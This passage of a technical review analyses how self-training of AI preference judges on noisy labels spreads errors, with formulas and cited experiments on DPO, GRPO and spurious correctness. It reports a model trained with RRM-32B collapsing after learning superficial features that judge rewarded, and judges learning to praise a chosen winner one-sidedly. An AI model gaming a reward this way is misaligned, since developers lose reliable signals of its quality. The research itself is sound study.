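If developers keep every match, 0.3% of the surviving traces on easy pairs are wrong, compared with 31% on hard pairs. The overall share is 4.1%, and hard pairs account for 94% of the wrong traces. The judge can therefore learn from many wrong traces on hard pairs even when the overall rate is low. Putting the two averages into the first formula would underestimate the overall share at 1.8%.

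DPO makes the imbalance worse because each contrast needs one trace that matches the label and one that doesn't. With eight traces, an easy pair yields both verdicts only 34% of the time, while a hard pair does so 99% of the time. If developers take one contrast from each pair that yields both, hard pairs supply 42% of the contrasts despite making up a fifth of the data. About 17.7% of the contrasts then favour the wrong verdict, although only 11% of the labels are wrong. Using every combination of a matching and a non-matching trace would raise that 17.7% to 22%.

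The table compares the designs under both sets of assumptions. For supervised training, it gives the share of kept traces with the wrong verdict. For DPO, it gives the share of contrasts that favour the wrong verdict, and for GRPO the share of upward weight that goes to wrong verdicts.

| Design | All pairs alike (20% of labels wrong) | Easy and hard pairs (11% of labels wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 25% | 13% |
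| Keep every match | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Keep one match from 4 samples | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| Keep one match from 15 samples | 19.8% | 9.3% |
| Rationalise every pair | 20% | 11% |
| DPO, 8 samples, one contrast per pair | 20% | 17.7% |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 20% | 19.9% |

Keeping every trace that matches the label gives the lowest share of wrong traces in both columns, but it teaches the judge less about hard pairs. In the second example, hard pairs supply only 12% of the surviving traces because fewer of their traces match. Keeping one match per pair restores them to roughly 20%, their share of the data. Developers who want the judge to improve on hard pairs may reasonably accept a higher share of wrong traces.

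### Dropping easy pairs

Some developers also remove items that the judge gets right every time. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, researchers at DeepSeek sampled three traces for each item, rejected those that didn't match the label, and dropped any item on which all three matched. *EQA-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for embodied agents, uses a similar rule for numerical scores.

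Unanimous agreement with the label is good evidence that the label is correct, so this rule removes the cleanest part of the data. With three traces per pair, it raises the faulty share from 7.7% to 15.2% in the uniform example and from 4.1% to 18.4% in the easy-and-hard one. The share rises because the rule removes a larger fraction of the right traces than of the wrong ones, about 85% compared with about a fifth in the easy-and-hard example. Losing those right traces may matter little if a judge learns very little from pairs it has already mastered. The DeepSeek researchers also relabelled part of one dataset because of quality problems, which reduces the number of label errors.

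Selecting difficult items concentrates label errors in other fields too. *ImageNet-A* is a set of photographs chosen because an image classifier failed on them. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reran that selection rule, about 24% of the selected photographs had wrong labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 45 film-review sentences whose sentiment labels a large model had rated less than about 0.7% probable, and 75% of those labels were wrong.

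The number of traces that match a preference label similarly indicates how likely the label is to be right. In the easy-and-hard example, if only one of eight traces matches the label, the label is wrong 88% of the time. Keeping one matching trace per pair gives that trace the same weight as one from a pair where all eight matched.

Xu and colleagues sample four traces per item and train first on items where all four match the label, and last on items where only one does. In the same example, this order would start with pairs where 0.5% of labels are wrong and end with pairs where 51% are. In their experiments, the order made almost no difference to pairwise judging but mattered a good deal for finding errors in individual reasoning steps.

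If no trace matches, the pair usually has no effect on training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) calls such label errors silent. It examined programming tasks in which tests decide whether a fix earns a reward. Among tasks that the model had never solved before training, those with faulty tests earned a reward on 0.8% of training attempts, compared with 7.6% for sound tasks. Removing never-solved tasks therefore removed errors that had little influence anyway, and left faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved. For *Magistral* (2025), a reasoning model from Mistral AI, researchers sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and removed the unsolved problems and the easiest ones. They note that a reference answer is more likely to be wrong when the model consistently gives the same different answer. Removing unsolved problems takes out some of those errors,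 but removing easy problems raises the share of errors among the rest.

### When judges and annotators make the same mistake

The formulas also assume that the judge and the annotators make unrelated mistakes. If both favor longer answers, wrong labels and wrong verdicts will tend to occur on the same pairs, and the filter will keep the faulty traces.

Suppose, as before, that 20% of labels and 25% of verdicts are wrong overall, but one pair in ten has a feature that misleads every annotator and also misleads the judge on 90% of the traces for that pair. On the remaining pairs, mistakes are independent. The faulty share of matching traces then rises from 7.7% to 14.1%.

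The pass rate also rises, from 65% to 77%. Developers who watched only the pass rate would think the second judge was better, though the two are equally accurate. If the judge is instead especially good at the pairs that confuse annotators, fewer faulty traces get through than the formula predicts.

### What the filter throws away

Wrong labels also remove good reasoning. In the first example, 75 of 100 traces reach the right verdict, and the filter rejects 15 of them because their labels are wrong. When every pair is alike, the filter always rejects a fraction ε of right verdicts. In the easy-and-hard example, it rejects 5% of right verdicts on easy pairs and 35% on hard pairs, where the judge already reaches fewer right verdicts.

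The rejected traces are much more mixed than the surviving ones. In the first example, 15 of the 35 rejected traces (43%) have the right verdict. Supervised fine-tuning only leaves those traces out, whereas DPO and GRPO train the judge away from them.

On one task in the coding experiment, the model made 40 attempts during training. Thirty did what the user had asked but received no reward, and the only rewarded attempt went beyond the request. Training that compares attempts with one another would push the model away from the 30 good solutions and towards unnecessary work.

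More sampling can't recover the sound reasoning lost on mislabelled pairs. Stroebl and colleagues regard wrongful rejections as a smaller problem than false passes, since a model can keep trying until a correct solution gets through. They acknowledge that a checker might reject every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. For a judge choosing between two verdicts, it happens on every mislabelled pair, because the right verdict conflicts with the label. More samples can only add rejected sound traces or accepted faulty ones.

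The filter also discards correctly labeled pairs if the judge never reaches the right verdict. In the contract experiment, 253 examples had no matching trace, and 153 of them involved three of the 17 statements the model had to check. Nayakanti and colleagues compared the filtered method with training directly on all the recorded verdicts, without reasoning. Direct training was 21 percentage points more accurate on those three statements and 8 points more accurate on the other 14. The researchers think the missing examples explain part of that gap, though they trained each model only once and the two methods differed in other ways.

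## Does theory predict that errors grow or shrink over many rounds?

In theory, errors shrink over many rounds if wrong labels are a minority among the pairs that the judge treats alike, and grow if they are a majority. If the judge memorises individual pairs, errors neither shrink nor grow, because it learns every wrong label. These results come from simple models of training, so they predict the direction of change better than its size.

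### Repeating the one-round formula

Suppose developers keep every trace that matches the label, and the retrained judge reproduces the mix of verdicts that passed. If 90% of the surviving traces reached the right verdict, the judge will be right 90% of the time in the next round. Suppose also that it can't tell mislabelled pairs from correctly labelled ones, so it is equally accurate on both. The one-round formula then links the judge's accuracy in round t, written p_t, to its accuracy in the next round:

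$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the right verdict by (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong, the odds quadruple each round. A judge that starts at 60% accuracy has odds of 1.5, which rise to 6 and then 24, so its accuracy rises to 86% and then 96%.

| Type of pair | Verdict tracked | Labels for that verdict | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
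|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Right | 80% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shared bias | Right | 40% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Contested | Majority's choice | 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

If label errors are random, noisier labels slow the judge's improvement but don't reverse it. The judge passes 90% accuracy after two rounds if 20% of labels are wrong, and after nine rounds if 45% are.

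Errors grow instead when annotators share a bias. If they choose the worse response on 60% of a recognisable type of pair, such as pairs where the worse response is longer, the judge drops below chance in the second round. A more accurate starting judge only delays this. A judge that starts at 95% accuracy falls below 50% in the eighth round.

Real datasets probably contain several kinds of error at once, which can make early progress misleading. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong on four-fifths of the pairs, a shared bias makes 60% of labels wrong on the rest, and the judge starts at 60% accuracy on both. Its overall accuracy rises to 84% and then 87% in the first two rounds, but falls to 86% and 85% in the next two and eventually to 80%. The pass rate keeps rising while accuracy falls, which hides the decline.

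On contested pairs, a judge that starts undecided picks the side favored by a 60% majority 84% of the time after four rounds and 98% after ten. The formula depends only on the share of labels on each side, so the result is the same whether the other 40% are mistakes or sincere preferences. The process that removes random errors therefore also makes the judge pick a modest majority's side almost every time.

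### How the training method changes the end point

If training instead keeps one matching trace per pair, with many samples per pair and 20% of labels wrong, accuracy goes to about 80% in the first round and stays close to that.

The outcome depends on the number of traces sampled per pair. With 15 traces, accuracy settles at 81%. With four, it rises from 60% to 82%, 88% and 91% in successive rounds, and slowly approaches 100%. In general, accuracy settles below 100% only if the number of traces is greater than (1 − ε)/ε. On a pair type with a 60/40 split, the frequency of the majority's verdict settles at 64% with four traces and 60% with 15. This design preserves random errors as well as minority opinion.

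Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several training methods maximise an average of the form 𝔼[h(m)], where m is the probability that a sampled answer to a given question passes the check. The function h always increases with m, but its shape differs between methods, which gives a way to compare them.

Their analysis treats the check as correct, but wrong labels fit into it easily. If a judge reaches the right verdict with probability p on every pair of some type, the average becomes

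$$(1-\varepsilon)\,h(p) + \varepsilon\,h(1-p)$$

| Method | h(m) | Accuracy that maximises the average, if ε is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every matching trace | m | 100% |
| One match per pair, from many samples | log m | 1 − ε |
| GRPO with large groups | 2 arcsin √m | 100% |

The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a judge that never gave the labelled verdict on mislabelled pairs would do very badly on this measure. Training therefore leaves some probability on both verdicts. For GRPO, the average equals a constant plus (1 − 2ε) times its value with correct labels, so random errors make the slope shallower without moving the peak.

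DPO can move faster than any of these. If training reaches the minimum of the DPO loss, one round multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε raised to the power 1/β, where β is the scaling number in that loss. At β = 0.1, a common setting, one round has the effect of ten rounds of keeping every match, and moves a judge from 50% to 98% on a 60/40 pair type. Developers usually stop well before the minimum, so the real shift is likely to be smaller.

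All of this assumes that the judge treats similar pairs alike. Davis and Recht note that if a model is flexible enough, the choice of h makes no difference to the optimum, because the model can give all its probability to answers that pass the check. A judge's answer passes when it matches the recorded label. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a judge that memorises them will be right on exactly 80% of its training pairs and will give the recorded choice with full confidence on every contested pair.

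### Loss of variety

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a similar loop for image generators. Users see several images, pick one, and the next model trains on the images they picked. If users choose from many images at a time, the probability of an image x changes as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(x) = \pi_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{r}]}$$

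π_t is the model in round t, and r(x) measures how much users like the image. The recurrence for judges is a special case with two outcomes, where the probability of passing the label filter takes the place of e^r.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average therefore stops rising only when the less popular outputs have disappeared and all those that remain are equally popular. They also show that t rounds of this process have the same effect as one round of standard preference training with β = 1/t, which matches the comparison with DPO above.

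An experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the same narrowing. When the simulated users preferred airplanes to the nine other classes in a standard image dataset, the retrained models produced more and more images of airplanes.

Adding data from outside the loop limits the narrowing. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each round also includes a fixed share of original data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution. Suppose half of a judge's training traces in each round come unfiltered from the original judge. On a 60/40 pair type, an undecided judge then settles at 59% for the majority instead of approaching 100%. But where 20% of labels are wrong at random, a judge that starts at 60% accuracy settles at 76%, so mixing preserves disagreement but also leaves errors in place. Mixing is also a weak defence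 against deliberately bad choices. In the airplane experiment, a limited amount of real data did not stop malicious selection from steering the model.

### When does learning turn into collapse?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what GRPO does with an unreliable checker. The checker's true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it rewards, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. The difference is called Youden's index:

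$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often. When a judge is trained on labels with flip rate ε, a right verdict matches the label with probability 1 − ε and a wrong verdict matches it with probability ε, so J is the difference, 1 − 2ε. If 20% of labels are wrong, J is 0.6.

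Rad and colleagues derive an equation for b, the probability of a wrong answer to a given prompt. For a judge, b is 1 − p.

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2$$

Here t is training time, η is the step size, and σ(b) is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. One factor of b(1 − b) arises because GRPO learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, and few such comparisons are possible when b is close to 0 or 1. The other arises because a given change in the model's parameters changes a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

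The right-hand side has a minus sign in front, and everything else in it except J is positive, so wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when J is negative. When J is zero, training has no consistent direction. According to the researchers, noise slows learning when J is positive but leads to the same end point. For a judge, J reaches zero at a flip rate of 50%, the same threshold as in the recurrence.

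Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5, but their equations suggest that the delay grows late in training. With a perfect checker, the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², but if the checker rejects some right answers, it falls in proportion to 1/t. Reaching 1% error then takes ten times as long as reaching 10%, compared with about three times as long with a perfect checker. Mislabelled pairs always cause some right verdicts to be rejected, so a judge's error falls at the slower rate.

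The researchers tested the theory by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. The model wrote eight programs for each of 10,239 training problems. The researchers ran each program against tests, then flipped some of the results at random. They repeated each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of those problems.

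| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction clearly changes at J = 0, but the near-total collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a checker that is only slightly misleading. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers and hit the length limit. Those answers received no reward even when they were heading toward a correct solution, which would have lowered J further.

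The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because σ(b), the standard deviation of the rewards, differs. On a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ(b) is 0.19 when the checker's only errors are rejecting right answers and 0.44 when its only errors are accepting wrong ones. The equation therefore predicts that the model learns about 2.3 times as fast in the first case.

The evidence that noise leaves final accuracy unchanged is weaker. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, and the researchers draw no conclusion about final accuracy. They also switched off the KL penalty, a common addition that keeps a model close to its starting version. With the penalty on, their equation has a balance point between the starting error rate and zero. A smaller J moves that point closer to the starting rate, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning. *Checking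 the Checkers* uses this to explain why some experiments found that random noise caused a lasting loss of accuracy.

### Why a fixed label error is different

In the code experiment, the researchers drew errors separately for each program, so one correct program might fail while another correct attempt at the same problem could still pass. But a wrong preference label applies the same error to every trace on its pair, so for that pair the true-positive rate is 0, the false-positive rate is 1, and J is −1.

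A dataset with 20% wrong labels has an average J of 0.6 whether the noise is fresh or fixed. Fresh noise gives every pair a J of 0.6, while fixed errors give 80% of pairs a J of 1 and the rest a J of −1. For a mislabelled pair considered on its own, the GRPO equation predicts that the judge will learn the wrong verdict as quickly as it would learn the right one from a correct label.

Only learning from other pairs can prevent this. As a rough calculation, suppose that a share τ of the training pressure on each pair comes from the average label across all pairs, and the rest from the pair's own label. On a mislabelled pair, the average pushes towards the right verdict with strength 1 − 2ε and the pair's own label pushes away with strength 1. The right verdict gains ground if

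$$\tau > \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The share of the pressure that has to come from other pairs is just over half when 5% of labels are wrong, 62.5% when 20% are wrong, and 83% when 40% are wrong. Real transfer between pairs is uneven, since training a judge on a pair about chess openings probably has little effect on how it judges condolence letters.

The balance can also shift during training. Under the GRPO equation, a pair's pressure on its own odds is proportional to √(b(1 − b)). Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time on correctly labelled pairs and 10% of the time on mislabelled ones. Each mislabelled pair then exerts about three times as much pressure as each correctly labelled one. Longer training on the same pairs can therefore cause errors that the judge had avoided earlier.

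Most published models of noise don't cover fixed errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that four earlier analyses treat a checker's errors as independent from one answer to the next. *Checking the Checkers* cites a measured correlation of 0.53 between rule-based checkers' failures on eight answers to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

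Mahan et al. and Xu et al. use each pair only once, which gives the judge less opportunity to memorise it. Random label errors on new pairs then act much like fresh noise. But if the errors follow a feature the judge can recognise, such as length, the judge learns the same error again from new pairs. Experiments with deliberately wrong answer keys test how much this distinction matters.

### Does the judge end up with the annotators' biases?

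*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a checker with a consistent bias in linear regression, where a model estimates a set of coefficients from data. In each round, the model generates data points, and the checker accepts those that fit its own estimate of the correct coefficients closely enough. The next model trains on the accepted points.

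They prove that the model converges to the checker's coefficients, provided that the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the coefficients the model converges to. If the checker is unbiased, the model keeps improving. If it has a small bias, the model improves at first, because filtering removes random error, and then levels off or gets worse as the bias becomes the main source of error. A strongly biased checker can make the model worse than it was at the start.

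In one test, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds, each time keeping the 10% of its images that a checker rated most realistic. The final generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Weaker checkers led to an early plateau or to worse images.

Self-training checks a judge's verdicts against preference labels, so the theorem suggests that the judge will end up with the annotators' shared tendencies, such as a preference for longer answers. Random labeling errors have no consistent direction, so they shouldn't change this outcome. The comparison is loose, though, because linear regression has one correct set of coefficients, while contested pairs have no single correct verdict.

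Even an exact checker may not remove a model's errors. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also uses linear regression, but its checker compares answers with the truth and accepts those within a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance is small compared with the random variation in the generated answers, the starting model's error shrinks by a steady factor each round. If the tolerance is large, most answers pass and the next model keeps the old error. By analogy, the label filter is like a checker with a very large tolerance for bad reasoning.

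*Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also proves that if every round uses the same number of samples, n, the model has at least a one in four chance of falling short of the best result by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Each round adds new sampling noise, which never averages out. Increasing the number of samples from round to round removes this limit. For a judge, however, extra traces on the same pairs reduce only the sampling noise, because the wrong labels don't change.

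### Do faulty reasoning steps fade?

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee et al., 2024) examines whether faulty reasoning steps disappear when the filter checks only the final answer. Its simplest example has two steps with two options each, so two wrong steps cancel out and give the right answer. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, both steps are right in 36% of traces and both are wrong in 16%. Both kinds of trace pass the filter, so 31% of the surviving traces contain faulty reasoning.

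After retraining on those traces, the model gets each step right 69% of the time, then 84%, then 96%. The faulty share of surviving traces falls from 31% to 16% and then 4%. Chang and colleagues prove that faulty steps also disappear with any number of steps and options, under these assumptions:

- Every answer in the training set is correct.
- The retrained model exactly reproduces the frequencies in the surviving traces.
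- The starting model does better than chance at every step, or at every step but one.
- Its mistakes at each step are spread evenly over the wrong options.
- Each step depends only on the step before it.

Random label noise doesn't necessarily overturn the result. In the simplest example, if each trace's label independently has a 20% chance of being flipped, accuracy on each step still rises from 60% to 66%, 74% and 83% over three rounds. A label that is wrong for every trace does more harm, because only traces with exactly one wrong step pass the filter.

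The last assumption is the least plausible for a judge, which can always see the prompt and both responses when it gives its verdict and so can choose correctly without relying on its own argument. Chang and colleagues show that if the final step can also draw on the original question, the model learns in the first round to give the right answer even after a wrong step, and the faulty traces then stay in the training data permanently. They argue, though, that language models mostly use recent steps in practice.

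Their experiments enforced the assumption by showing three small language models only the previous step. The share of faulty traces fell as the theory predicted, and the models improved faster than expected because they exaggerated the most common patterns in their training data. On contested pairs, the same tendency would speed up the drift towards the majority.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for GRPO. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β. In a large group of traces, the average standardised reward for a sound trace is

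$$\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where s is the share of traces with sound reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training favours sound reasoning as long as α is greater than β. Random label errors multiply the gap between them by 1 − 2ε, and a fixed wrong label reverses it on that pair.

The gap between how often sound and unsound reasoning match the label is probably smaller for judges than for models solving mathematics problems, because a judge has only two possible verdicts and unsound reasoning reaches the correct one about half the time by luck. If sound reasoning reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time, the gap is 0.4 with accurate labels and 0.24 when 20% of labels are wrong at random. On an open-ended mathematics problem, where lucky guesses are rare, the gap would be close to 0.9 before any label noise.

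GRPO may also reduce the variety of sound arguments. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several lines of reasoning earn the same reward, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A judge that usually favours the more detailed response might therefore stop checking facts, if both habits matched the labels equally often.

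## Is the reasoning sound when the verdict matches the label?

The reasoning is often unsound even when the verdict matches the label, because a judge that guesses between two options passes the label filter half the time. Zelikman and colleagues warned in 2022 that binary decisions "yield many poor rationales" and described filtering out bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem. Researchers now use the term "spurious correctness" for a verdict that matches the label but rests on unsound reasoning.

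Suppose, as before, that sound reasoning picks the better response 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 50%, and that 60% of a judge's traces are sound. If every label is correct, 27% of the traces that pass the label filter are unsound. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the share rises to 31%, and four-fifths of those unsound traces come from correctly labelled pairs. Most of the unsound traces would therefore still pass if the labels were corrected.

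Drawing more samples can make this worse. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, STaR reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on that reasoning produced worse models. In arithmetic, the written steps became nonsensical. Judge developers who draw eight or 15 traces per pair rely on the same kind of randomness.

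In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human-written critiques of the same HelpSteer3 pairs. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialised seven-billion-parameter judge. On 500 mathematics problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid working. Mathematics researchers often drop true-or-false questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply an answer, but a preference pair always has two options.

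*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a flawed critique that reaches the correct verdict. A user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Response A leaves out the product's name and runs over the limit, and response B does neither. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose B, as the human expert did. o3 points out the missing name and the excess length. o3-mini praises B's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the count. The label filter would keep both critiques, and a judge trained on o3-mini's could learn to trust a response's description of itself.

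### Training only on proven reasoning

In formal logic, a program can check the reasoning itself. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogicGuide, a tool that does this while a language model writes. The model first translates the problem's assumptions into formal statements. Before it draws each conclusion, a theorem prover lists the inferences that follow from those statements, and the model must pick one.

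The researchers ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B, an early open model from Meta, on PrOntoQA. Each PrOntoQA problem consists of a list of rules, such as "every dog is a mammal", and a statement to mark true or false. The model attempted 200 problems that needed one to five steps each, and was tested on problems it hadn't seen.

| Traces used for training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
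| All correct answers, without LogicGuide | No meaningful improvement |
| All correct answers, with LogicGuide | From 72% to 80% after one round |
| Only correct answers that LogicGuide certified | Up to 86% |

The two conditions with LogicGuide differ because the model sometimes ran out of valid inferences and guessed. Half of those guesses would be right by chance, and the ordinary filter kept the correct ones. Guessing at the end also violates the assumption behind Chang and colleagues' proof that faulty steps become rarer over rounds.

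This small experiment used one model and had no wrong labels, since every answer in PrOntoQA is correct by construction. It still suggests how a strong check would handle a wrong label. A valid proof leads to the true answer, which would not match the wrong label, so the strict condition would usually keep no solutions for that problem. The exceptions would come from mistranslated assumptions, which led guided models to prove a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions. However, a theorem prover cannot certify that one condolence letter is kinder than another, and Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language is often too ambiguous to formalise.

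### Measuring spurious correctness

Without a proof, researchers need something else to compare the judge's reasoning with. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) uses a reference rationale, a written explanation of why the preferred response is better. A second model, called a meta-reward model, picks out the decisive differences between the responses from the reference, such as a factual error. It then passes or fails the judge's reasoning based on whether it identifies those differences. If the reference cites a calculation error and the judge cites poor tone, the judge fails even though it chose the preferred response.

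The spurious correctness rate is the share of matching verdicts whose reasoning fails this check:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{matching verdicts whose reasoning fails}}{\text{all matching verdicts}}$$

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references and also served as the meta-reward model. For five of the judges, the table gives label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and spurious correctness on three benchmarks.

| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, RewardBench 2 | S-Corr, PPE-Preference |
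|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

These judges have nearly the same label accuracy, but their rates of spurious correctness differ about tenfold on HelpSteer3. Stronger models generally had lower rates. Lai and colleagues also say that step-by-step reasoning lowers the rate. This holds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate than its chat version on all three benchmarks.

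The rates depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's spurious correctness rate on HelpSteer3 is 12.4% here, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports 26.1% for the same model and dataset. Comparisons between judges under the same method are more reliable than any single rate.

Lai and colleagues then tested whether spurious correctness affects training when a judge supplies the rewards. They used two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose label accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points on all three benchmarks. Each judge trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, giving it +1 when the judge preferred its response to one from another model and −1 otherwise. Rewards climbed steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B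 collapsed. It had presumably learned to produce whatever superficial features RRM-32B rewarded.

These two judges differ in size and training as well as in spurious correctness, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the collapse. Across seven judges, Lai and colleagues found that the share of all HelpSteer3 verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned correlated at 0.947 with the quality of the models the judges trained, while label accuracy correlated at only 0.366. Much of that gap seems to come from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.81, so label accuracy was a reasonable guide among them too.

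### What training on labels does to the reasoning

Lai and colleagues trained two versions of a judge from each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the label, and the other only if its reasoning also passed the check against the reference. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper open model, did the checking during training.

| Judge | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, RewardBench 2 | S-Corr, PPE-Preference |
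|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B, label reward only | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 8B, label and rationale reward | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| 14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B, label reward only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| 14B, label and rationale reward | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Rewarding label matches alone clearly worsened the 14B judge's reasoning on every benchmark, although its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. The 8B judge's reasoning changed little, improving slightly on HelpSteer3. Rewarding the rationale as well lowered spurious correctness in all six comparisons and did not reduce accuracy relative to the starting models.

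Judges that reasoned better also trained better models. The model trained with the 14B judge that had learned from both rewards averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the judge that had learned from labels alone and 59.1 for the untrained judge. At 8B, the model did slightly worse with the judge trained on labels alone than with the untrained judge, averaging 57.6 compared with 58.1.

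*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found the same decline using reasons from human annotators. It broke each annotator's explanation into separate points and measured the share that a judge also raised. Training on label matches alone lowered that share from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share rose to 37.2% when the reward multiplied label agreement by a score for the judge's reasons. On creative writing, which had different annotators, this combined reward raised the share much less, from 23.9% to 25.3%, while the label reward lowered it to 16.8%.

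Training also changed how the judge argued. Before training, 17.8% of its points praised one response without comparing it with the other. The label reward raised this to 62.0%, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.05%. The researchers suspect that the judge trained with the label reward was choosing a winner first and then praising it. During training, both versions agreed with the labels about equally often, so a developer who tracked only label agreement wouldn't have noticed the difference.

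A judge can have valid reasons that the annotator didn't write down, so low overlap with a human's list doesn't prove bad reasoning. Even the strongest models tested covered only about 40% of the human points. The rise in one-sided praise is stronger evidence of decline because it doesn't depend on which points the annotator chose to mention.

Dropping the label and rewarding only the reasons didn't work either. The judge learned to list the right points and then give a verdict that contradicted them.

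### What if the reference explains a wrong label?

A reference rationale is only as reliable as the label it explains. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record the preferred response without an explanation, so Lai and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Pro the label and asked it to justify the choice. They instructed the model not to decide the winner itself and, if the responses had no important differences, to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the label. As with rationalisation, the model therefore argues confidently for the worse response when the label is wrong, and gives a one-sided argument when the pair is contested.

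When Gemini-3-Pro judged PPE-Preference without seeing the labels, it disagreed with 37% of them. It also wrote the references, where it had to defend those same labels. Some of its disagreements were surely its own mistakes, but on many pairs it probably argued for a choice it would have rejected without the label.

In training, a sound trace on a mislabelled pair gets no reward because its verdict doesn't match the label. A trace whose verdict matches the wrong label is rewarded if it makes the same bad argument as the reference. Comparing traces with references could still reduce the harm from wrong labels if bad arguments vary more than good ones. In the earlier example, the filter keeps 60 right verdicts and five wrong ones. If 70% of the right ones match their references but only 30% of the wrong ones do, the share of wrong verdicts falls from 7.7% to 3.4%. If both match equally often,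 the share doesn't change.

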